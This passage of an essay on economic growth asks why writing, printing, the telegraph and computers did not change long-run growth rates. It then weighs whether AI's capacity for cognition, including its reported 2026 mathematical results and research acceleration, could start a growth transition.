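Level effects and bottlenecks can explain why these four inventions did not change the long-run growth rate. But they remain a problem for *knowledge-based accounts*, which trace growth transitions to new ways of creating, sharing or applying knowledge.

The table compares the four cases. Its last row gives a rough judgement of how large a lasting change in growth would have to be to be visible in the surviving data.

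| | Writing | Printing | Telegraph | Computers and internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Storing | Copying | Transmitting | Processing, plus the other three |
| Fall in cost | Unknown | English books 13 times cheaper relative to wages in a century | New York–Chicago telegram 74% cheaper in 40 years | Calculation over a trillion times more efficient than by hand |
| Share of the economy | Unknown, probably small | 0.02% to 0.11% of English income | 0.14% of American income in 1888 | 3% to 4% of American business income |
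| Early users | Scribes and officials | Readers, mostly in towns | Merchants, railways, newspapers | Large firms, later almost everyone |
| Estimated gain | Nobody has measured it | 1% to 2% of output by 1600 | About 1% of American income | Output per hour 15% higher by 2004 |
| Delay before the gain | Unknown | Up to a century | Days for prices, years for railways | About 40 years |
| Smallest visible change in growth | A several-fold rise | About 0.2 points a year for two centuries | About half a point a year | About half a point a year |

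People spent little on each invention itself, and most of its value depended on something else, such as grain to collect, techniques worth printing, ships to fill or offices to reorganise.

The case of writing provides very little evidence either way, because the population estimates are so rough. Computers are the hardest case for a knowledge-based account to explain. They had the largest fall in cost and the widest use, and the figures are good enough to show that the surge of 1995 to 2004 did not last.

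### What Hanson and Mokyr claim

Robin Hanson, who proposed the growth modes, gives the boldest version of the account in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation* (2022). He defines a *meta-innovation* as an improvement in how people try out new methods and spread the good ones. He argues that growth jumped only when a very large meta-innovation arrived, and that each one helped people spread innovations rather than create them. For example, early humans began to grow in number faster than other animals once they could reliably copy one another's behaviour.

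In *A History Of Foom*, his explanation of farming is that seeds and animals carry improvements inside them. A farmer can plant a better variety of wheat without knowing how anyone bred it, whereas a forager who wants better arrows has to learn how to make them. Farmers also stay in one place, so traders can find them, and long trade routes let each improvement reach many more people.

Hanson thinks industrial growth began with British farmers who ran small trials of crops and methods. They reported the results through societies and journals to farmers in similar conditions. Such networks of specialists worked even better for machines, which depend less on local soil and weather.

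Hanson admits that these are guesses. He says his explanation of farming is plausibly, "though hardly surely", right, and he is least certain about industry. In *The Growth Groove Game*, he doubted that trade had been crucial to farming, because some foragers had also traded over long distances.

The historian Joel Mokyr makes a narrower claim, about the Industrial Revolution rather than growth transitions in general. He thinks that most growth before 1750 came from trade and better institutions. Medieval Europeans invented the mechanical clock and movable type, but most people worked in farming, where progress was very slow. Mokyr (2020) concludes in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation* that innovation before the Industrial Revolution was too weak to add much to growth.

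Mokyr's explanation is that people knew too little about why their techniques worked. They made iron without metallurgy and farmed without soil science. He argues that inventing a technique requires some minimum understanding of nature, but that having this understanding does not guarantee anyone will invent it.

### The objection

The case against a knowledge-based account goes like this:

1. If better ways of handling knowledge cause growth transitions, great improvements of this kind should have caused some.
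2. Writing, printing, the telegraph and the computer were great improvements of this kind.
3. None of them caused a growth transition.
4. So the account is false, or it leaves something out.

The argument counts against the claim that a large improvement in handling knowledge is enough to start a transition, but not against the weaker claim that every transition needed one. Similarly, most sparks do not start forest fires, but that does not show that fires start without sparks.

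Hanson accepts the third step for most of these cases. In a note added to his 2022 article, he lists writing and electronic computing and communication among the changes that looked like big meta-innovations but did not seem to alter the growth rate. He suggests that they were "important enabling factors, but not sufficient on their own".

### Knowledge that people can use

Hanson's note is in effect a reply to the first step. Better transmission may do little unless people are also discovering things worth sending and can use them.

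Mokyr explains why people who have written instructions may still be unable to use them. Nobody can write down everything a technique requires, and even a simple recipe assumes that the cook knows when water is boiling. Mokyr calls this extra knowledge *competence*, and thinks Britain's advantage lay largely in its many skilled mechanics, who could make new machines work even when the idea came from France. A printed manual can therefore have no effect in a country that lacks such people.

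The farmers in Hanson's story did all three jobs. They ran trials to discover what worked, shared the results in journals, and wrote for people who already knew how to farm. The telegraph improved only transmission.

This reply fits much of the evidence, including China's failure to industrialise despite its cheap books. But it undermines Hanson's claim that the transitions came from better ways to spread innovations rather than to create them. If the spread of innovations were the main limit on growth, printing and the telegraph should have raised it more.

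People can also use this reply to explain away any failure of a new way of handling knowledge to speed up growth, by saying that another ingredient was missing. Hanson gives a useful rule against this in *The Growth Groove Game*, arguing that anyone who credits writing with the Industrial Revolution must explain why it had a weak effect on growth before 1800 and a strong one afterwards. A threshold could explain the difference, and Hanson himself suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. But we can't test the theory with a threshold that people locate only after growth has sped up.

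Mokyr's version is easier to test because he specifies what was missing, which is an understanding of why techniques worked. If he is right, industries whose inventors had more of this understanding should have kept improving for longer. The early decades of the Industrial Revolution count against him, because craftsmen transformed textiles with little science, but the chemical and electrical industries after 1870 fit his account well.

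### Information first, growth later

Another reply is that the inventions did cause growth transitions, but so much later that people credited something else. The engineer J. Storrs Hall proposes this in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*. He calls each transition a "ka-boom", in which the "ka" is a change in how people handle information and the "boom" is the physical use of what they learn.

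Hall pairs industry with printing and science, and farming with writing and "proto-writing", such as cave pictures and tally marks. He calls computers and the internet the "ka" of a transition that has not happened yet.

Writing cannot have caused farming, because it appeared about five thousand years after farming began. The known examples of the clay tokens that preceded writing also date from after farming began. The only remaining candidates are cave pictures and tally marks, which are more than 30,000 years old.

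The last column divides each lag by the time world output took to double before the transition, so that lags from periods of slow and fast growth are easier to compare.

| Information change | Growth transition | Lag | Lag in doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave pictures and tally marks | Farming | Over 20,000 years | About 0.1 |
| Printing | Industry | About 350 years | About 0.4 |
| Computers | None by 2026 | About 75 years so far | About 5 so far |

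If a transition normally followed within half a doubling, computers should have produced one within about eight years of the first commercial machines. Hall could count from the internet of the 1990s instead, but about two doublings have passed even since then. In calendar years, however, the 75 years since the first commercial machines is not long. Hall's proposal does not specify which measure is right, so the past lags cannot count against it.

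A transition that would contradict Hall is also hard to imagine, because people are always changing how they record and share information, and some such change will precede any transition. The better test is to look for information changes that no transition followed. People in Australia made rock art for tens of thousands of years, yet most were still foragers when Europeans arrived. Chinese printing is another example. These cases show that Hall's information changes were not enough by themselves, although they may have been necessary.

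Hall does make one testable prediction. Like Hanson, he notes that scientific publishing grew at the industrial pace before the economy did. By analogy, he uses computing's doubling time of roughly one year to estimate the next growth mode. He expects the world economy to start growing by 70% to 100% a year, probably between the 2020s and the 2040s. Since nobody knows how fast proto-writing spread, the pattern rests on a single earlier case, and Hall calls it "a shot in the dark". If growth is still a few percent a year in 2050, the prediction will have failed, though someone could defend the general idea by allowing a longer lag.

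### How far to trust ancient growth rates

The third step of the objection also depends on data that may not be good enough. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, found most of the main estimates of growth before modern times extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Michael Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

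In a comment on Garfinkel's summary, Paul Christiano noted that a small error in the population estimates could reverse the apparent trend. Estimates of about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500 imply that growth sped up after AD 1. If the AD 1 population was really one and a half times the estimate, growth slowed down instead.

| Population in AD 1 | Growth per century, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per century, AD 1 to 1500 |
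|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| 255 million | 4.2% | 3.5% |

Christiano thinks the real error could easily be larger than this, so nobody can rule out that writing, or the alphabets that came later, raised the growth rate by half or more for a thousand years.

This is a good defence of the view that writing may have raised growth modestly. But it gives little support to the claim that writing caused a growth transition, which would show even in these data. It also doesn't support the case for the telegraph or the computer, whose effects economists can check against national accounts.

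Poor data also weaken the case *for* a knowledge-based account. Hanson's farming transition, and any argument about how fast it happened, rely on estimates for the same distant periods. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but much less so about anything earlier. He also suspects that economists exaggerate the role of innovation before then. Farming populations could have grown largely by clearing new land and raising more draught animals, while crops slowly adapted to new places. Some of that required new knowledge, but much of it was hard work with existing methods.

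### One long acceleration

A more radical reply is that the whole search for transitions is a mistake. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treats economic history since 10,000 BC as a single acceleration with random shocks. Leaving out the shocks and some smaller terms, his equation is:

$$g = sY^{B}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of world output, $Y$ is the level of output, and $s$ is a constant. Growth is steady if $B$ is 0 and speeds up as the economy gets larger if $B$ is above 0. Roodman estimates $B$ at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

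In an article for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Roodman explains why this might happen. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of technology and one unit of everything else it needs, such as workers and equipment, and produces one unit of output. It invests enough to double both. Output rises fourfold, because twice the workers and equipment are using technology that is twice as good. If the economy then invests four more units in each, both rise from two to six and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because better technology multiplies the output of all the workers and machines.

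On a suitable graph, farming and industry become what Roodman calls "gentle undulations" around a straight line. No invention then has to produce a transition of its own. If writing made world output 10% higher, the equation implies that growth would be about 5% faster from then on, at 8.4% a century instead of 8%. Many such contributions could add up to a huge acceleration, although nobody could detect any one of them. Roodman mentions printing and the web as ideas that helped other ideas to spread.

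However, the equation doesn't fit the Industrial Revolution well. When Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even when he included the data before each date. He concludes that the nineteenth century probably broke with the past. *The Industrial Revolution* (Clark 2014) similarly finds that productivity growth in England rose from near zero to almost 1% a year within about fifty years of 1800, though other estimates put the start of growth two centuries earlier.

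The evidence for acceleration before then is weak. Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population figures up to 1700 and got a range for $B$ of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with steady growth. Christiano replied that a smooth acceleration is still the simpler theory, and that a few steady growth modes fit the years since 1500 badly. Both objections are reasonable, and better curve-fitting will not decide between them while the early data are so poor.

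Information inventions do not explain the surprises in Roodman's results, either. Growth was unusually fast in the age of the telegraph, but that was also the age of railways and steam. The four most recent figures, from 1990 to 2019, were unusually low for the model, even though the internet spread around the world in those years.

The objection therefore does not refute a smooth version of the knowledge-based account, which does not predict a jump after each invention. This is partly because the smooth version makes each invention's contribution too small to test. Even a perfect fit would not show that knowledge caused the growth, since $Y$ measures total output, and larger markets could produce the same curve by letting people specialise more.

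### Four famous inventions

If each great improvement in handling knowledge had a 50% chance of starting a growth transition, all four would fail to start one only about 6% of the time. If the chance were 10%, all four would fail about 66% of the time. At the 5% significance level, four failures rule out only a chance above about 53%.

Even that calculation treats the four cases as a fair sample. They are famous inventions that people picked for this puzzle because none has a growth transition of its own. Adding paper, the alphabet, postal services, the telephone, radio and television would bring the number of failures to ten and lower the limit to about 26%. Adding scientific societies and journals might add a success, if Hanson is right about industry. The result depends on which cases are included, and everyone choosing them already knows how growth turned out.

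The same argument would defeat rival theories. On one popular theory, growth transitions come from new sources of energy. Farming gave people far more food from each piece of land, and industry gave them coal. But windmills, oil, electricity and nuclear power started no new transitions. There have been only two transitions since people began to farm, so almost every great invention of any kind has failed to start one. The four cases are therefore good evidence that better information technology is not enough to start a transition, but they do not favour energy, trade or institutions over knowledge.

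Regional comparisons could provide more cases. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, and if Hanson is right, population should have grown faster where seeds and animals could travel further. Some archaeologists estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, and the studies Garfinkel reviewed suggest that growth surged at different times in different regions, typically when intensive farming began. But remains from some periods can survive better than remains from others, and Hanson notes in *Testing My Growth Model* that apparent revolutions may only be gaps in the record. Garfinkel gives about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for telling sudden transitions from smooth acceleration.

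## Whether AI differs because it performs cognition

Some economists expect AI to affect growth differently from writing, printing and the telegraph because it can do part of the thinking. The earlier technologies helped people share ideas, but they did not add to the number of minds at work or make anyone think faster. A telegram, for example, needed one person to write it and another to decide what to do about it.

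### The permanent shortage

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Robin Hanson describes human time and attention as "the one permanent shortage in our entire economy". About two thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages. He thinks much of the rest pays for labour indirectly, because company profits largely reflect the earlier efforts of entrepreneurs. By comparison, he expected that even radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than 10% of American GDP.

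By Hulten's theorem, total output would rise by about 6.7% if AI made all labour 10% more productive, whereas free telegrams would have raised American output in 1888 by about 0.14%.

Machines have replaced workers for centuries without speeding up growth, so Hanson has to explain why smarter machines would. He pictures tasks as a landscape in which the highest ground is the work people do best, and machines as a rising sea. So far the sea has covered a few tasks at a time, making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, cut the pay of saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers. Hanson argues that growth would jump if the sea reached a wide plateau, where a small improvement would let machines take over a huge number of tasks at once.

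Firms could then make new workers much faster than parents and schools can raise them. Hanson thinks this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. Labour would also get cheaper as fast as computing does. As the economy grew, people would spend more on improving computers, which would make labour cheaper still.

Hanson expected the plateau because he was thinking of software copies of particular human brains. A good copy could do nearly every task about as well as a person, so machines would catch up with people at many tasks at once. Today's AI models are much better at some tasks than at others, so they may take over work more gradually than he imagined.

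### Workers that firms could copy

Erdil and Besiroglu reply to the objection that past technologies did not speed up growth. They accept that electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers left American growth at about 2% per person, and that this justifies a low starting probability that any new technology will speed it up. They think even working fusion reactors would not lead to *explosive growth*, which they define as growth in world output of more than 30% a year.

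Erdil and Besiroglu make an exception for AI that could do most or all jobs cheaply. Firms can invest in more machines and power stations, but not in a larger population. If they could buy AI workers and copy the best ones, they could increase labour as easily as equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

Suppose one great invention in fifty starts a growth transition, so that AI's starting probability is 2%. Raising it to 50% would require evidence 49 times as likely to appear if AI will start a transition as if it will not. The main evidence offered is that almost all standard growth models predict, or at least allow, explosive growth once firms can buy labour. But these models share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings would be.

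The record of earlier inventions is also weak evidence, since none of them could replace people in most jobs. The closest precedent is the feedback Michael Kremer described in the Malthusian economy, where more people produced more ideas, and those ideas allowed the population to grow. That feedback was slow because each new worker took many years to grow up. AI workers would restore it at a much faster pace.

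Whether AI would cause explosive growth depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough computing to match one human brain cost about $15,000. If it could do an average American's work, their simplest model predicts explosive growth even without new technology, as long as people save at least 20% of their income. If the brain does ten times as much calculation, which is also plausible, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save everything they earned. Computing has become cheaper since, but the estimate leaves out the robot bodies that many jobs would need.

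### When researchers become a form of capital

In the idea production function, cheaper communication raises research productivity, $\delta$. Growth later returns to a rate that depends on how fast the number of researchers, $L$, is growing. AI that can do research increases $L$.

Suppose AI could do all research while people still did all other work. If spending on AI and cheaper computing made the number of AI researchers grow by 20% a year, and $\lambda$ is 1, ideas would eventually grow by:

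$$\frac{20\%}{1-\phi} = 6.7\% \text{ a year if } \phi = -2, \text{ or } 12.5\% \text{ if } \phi = -0.6$$

If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, the same formula gives growth of 0.3% or 0.6%. The faster growth would last only as long as the number of AI researchers kept growing by 20% a year.

If AI could do all other work too, more research would raise production, and more production would support more research. If an economy doubled everything that money can buy, including research effort, its stock of ideas would eventually grow by a factor of $2^{\lambda/(1-\phi)}$. The table assumes that $\lambda$ is 1 and that capital received a third of income before there were AI workers.

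| What the economy doubles | Output eventually multiplies by |
|---|---|
| Machines, with the same number of people | 1.26 |
| Machines and AI workers, with no new ideas | 2 |
| Machines, AI workers and AI researchers, if $\phi$ = −2 | 2.52 |
| Machines, AI workers and AI researchers, if $\phi$ = −0.6 | 3.08 |

When the result is below 2, each doubling of the economy's machines takes longer than the last, so growth from investment alone fades. When the result is above 2, each doubling takes less time, and growth accelerates until something else runs short. Growth can accelerate even if ideas are getting much harder to find. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that doubling all purchased inputs would have to raise output by only about 60%, before counting any new ideas, for growth to accelerate.

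The result depends on AI replacing people in every essential task. If a laboratory still needs a technician to feed the mice, the technician's pace will eventually limit the research, however many AI researchers the laboratory buys.

### Computers took over calculation

Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised a team to calculate tables of logarithms, and dozens of its members only added and subtracted. The Mathematical Tables Project in New York employed hundreds of people on similar work from 1938. Calculation is a form of cognition, and electronic computers took over nearly all calculation without changing long-run growth.

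So performing some cognition is not enough to start a growth transition while other essential tasks stay slow.

AI differs more clearly in how many kinds of task it can do. A programmer had to specify every step for an older computer, so it was useful only for work that someone knew how to describe exactly. Few people could write exact rules for summarising a meeting or recognising a weak argument. A language model can learn these tasks from examples. This is a good reason to expect AI to spread to more tasks than calculation did, but we cannot tell from it how far AI will spread.

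### Language models as a way to organise knowledge

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that language models belong with writing, print and markets, which help people use what other people have learned. They reject the idea that the models are a new kind of mind. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them has to explain it. A language model similarly summarises a huge amount of human writing. When a programmer asks it to fix an error, the answer draws on the work of people who have fixed similar errors.

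If this is all that language models do, their main effect is to make existing knowledge easier to access. Experience with print and the internet would then suggest a level effect. Models should also do well on problems that people have already solved and badly on unsolved ones.

Results in mathematics since the summer of 2026 contradict that prediction. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model. About 63% were full solutions, and another 27% solved special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

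Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing time, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each result. That is at most a month or two of a mathematician's pay, for problems that specialists had often failed to solve for decades.

Later in October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science that the work needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. On 20 November, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most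 famous open problem in mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. Of the top 100, people and AI resolved 32 in six months. That is eight times the previous record for a whole year, and more than the total from 1992 to 2025.

Nobody had written these answers down before, so language models do more than help people find existing knowledge, though they still build on it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own methods in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Farrell and his co-authors may therefore be right about where the models get their material. But mathematicians also make discoveries by applying old methods to new problems, and in the idea production function the result is a new idea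 whoever finds it.

The results have not yet affected the economy. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly, but the improvement is far too small to matter in practice. Aaronson expects useful applications once people understand the new ideas, or once AI applies them. Early printers could spread techniques cheaply but had few to print, whereas mathematicians now have far more discoveries than anyone has had time to read.

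### Faster research at an AI company

If AI can speed up research with commercial uses, we would expect to see it first at AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

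Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

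A doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain in research productivity that would fade as further progress became harder, or the start of a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did. The two would look the same in a single year of data. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so human researchers are still a bottleneck.

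METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to infer how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become from the company's report of an eightfold rise in code output. Suppose they used to spend half their time on code. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, eight times as much code implies $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8 times as much research. If researchers could not use more code without doing more of everything else, even instant coding would only have doubled their code output. The eightfold rise suggests that coding was not tied so strictly to other work, and Kwa concludes that research output more than doubled.

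Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes the extra code is as useful as the old code, but people have less reason to write only what they need when code takes almost no effort to produce. One reply describes testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often. Software releases rose much less than coding activity, which also suggests that much of the extra code is worth less.

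### Work without a clear answer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the time people take to adopt those products and change how they work. Better models speed up the first step most. The other two depend on contracts, safety rules, training and experience of what goes wrong, so on their account a hospital could take just as long to adopt a model even if models improved twice as fast.

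The economic figures so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption well, since most firms use AI lightly and report little effect on profits. Mathematics fits it less well, because OpenAI could solve the problems itself and post the answers without persuading mathematicians to reorganise their departments. AI companies have also adopted AI quickly, because they build the tools they use. Where AI can deliver a finished product without much help from customers, slow adoption will protect the old way of working less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

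But the finished product of most jobs is harder to define than a proof. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, though the two are almost level on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

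These weaknesses matter less in mathematics, where a wrong proof fails and a correct one is valuable even if it is badly written. In Epoch's work, someone has to decide what is worth finding out and whether the answer is good enough. Epoch's tests cover only one organisation, and models have improved so quickly that the result could soon be out of date. The tests are still good evidence that success on hard, well-defined problems does not guarantee success in an ordinary research job.

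Making text easier to produce has also created more work for readers. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals publish them, limited each person to two submissions a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education.

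Some of the additional papers contain real discoveries. But suppose a scientist used to read 100 abstracts to find five useful papers, and now has to read 200 to find six. Finding each useful paper takes about 33 abstracts instead of 20, so useful knowledge has become harder to find even though there is more of it. AI could help by sorting the papers if it can recognise the important ones, but Epoch found that it does this badly.

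### Judgement, experiments and physical work

Judgement is already a bottleneck in mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton expects checking and digesting the results on the problems he cares about to take months. Computer checking helps, but only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired fourteen others.

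Wilton also points out that mathematicians built up their collection of open problems over decades or centuries, and AI has used up a large part of it in six months. If people remain the main source of good new questions, progress will slow once AI has answered the old ones. Nicholas Williams, another contributor, thinks that working out what the good conjectures should be is an essential part of a mathematician's job. But no one has shown that this needs a person, and AI could both propose conjectures and work on them.

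Most sciences also need experiments. Suppose a company spends three years designing a drug and seven testing it, and one drug in ten works. Instant design would shorten the process from ten years to seven, but the company would still have to test ten drugs, on average, to find one that works. If AI also chose better candidates, so that one in five worked, the same number of tests would produce twice as many useful drugs. Better thinking can therefore replace some experiments, but nobody knows how many, because that depends on how much of nature researchers can predict without them.

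Physical work is a larger limit on Hanson's argument, because a computer that could do every office job would still leave work such as laying cables to people. Wages are about two thirds of income, but they include the pay of nurses, cleaners and electricians. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at about a third of spending.

Erdil and Besiroglu regard the difficulty of building general-purpose robots as one of the better objections to explosive growth. They think it is unlikely to be decisive, because estimates of the computing needed for different tasks suggest that full automation would follow the first large economic effects within thirty or forty years. That argument assumes that more computing is enough to make robots work, and it is less convincing if progress depends on slow trials in real homes and on building sites.

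Other physical limits look further away. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up land cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output could grow about a hundredfold before energy or land became a strict limit. The speed of construction could limit growth much sooner. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, while explosive growth would require the world to build at least twice that fast.

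People may also prefer that humans do some jobs. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, but audiences still follow human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences apply to 5% to 10% of today's tasks. This would leave room for an enormous rise in output but prevent complete automation.

### Some cognition, most of it, or everything production needs

People who disagree about AI and growth often make different claims about how much work it can do. The table separates them.

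| Claim | Position in late 2026 | What it implies for growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs some cognition | True, as it was of earlier computers | Perhaps 0.5 to 1.5 extra points a year for a decade or two, then a return to the old rate |
| AI performs most cognition | Close to true for solving well-defined mathematical problems, but not for office work in general | A much larger level effect, and faster discovery where experiments are not the bottleneck |
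| AI performs everything that production needs, including physical work | Not true | A growth transition, unless energy, construction or another input holds it back |

If AI did all cognitive work for free, and the elasticity of substitution was 0.5, output would rise by 50%. If the people it replaced then moved to other jobs, and were as good at them as the people already doing them, the remaining tasks would have 1.5 times as many resources. Output would rise by another 50%, to 2.25 times its original level. Spread over twenty years, that would add about four percentage points a year to growth, far more than computers did at their peak. Growth would fall back afterwards unless discovery had also become permanently faster.

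Even that would be much smaller than the change from farming to industry. A larger jump requires AI that can do nearly all work, because the last few tasks limit total output. In the earlier example of 100 workers and 100 essential tasks, suppose machines take over one more task each year.

| Tasks already automated | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 80 | 5% |
| 90 | 11% |
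| 95 | 25% |

Erdil and Besiroglu use a more general version of this calculation to argue that steady automation can produce slow growth for a long time and then very fast growth at the end. If machines can never do the last ten tasks, growth stops once they have taken over the other ninety.
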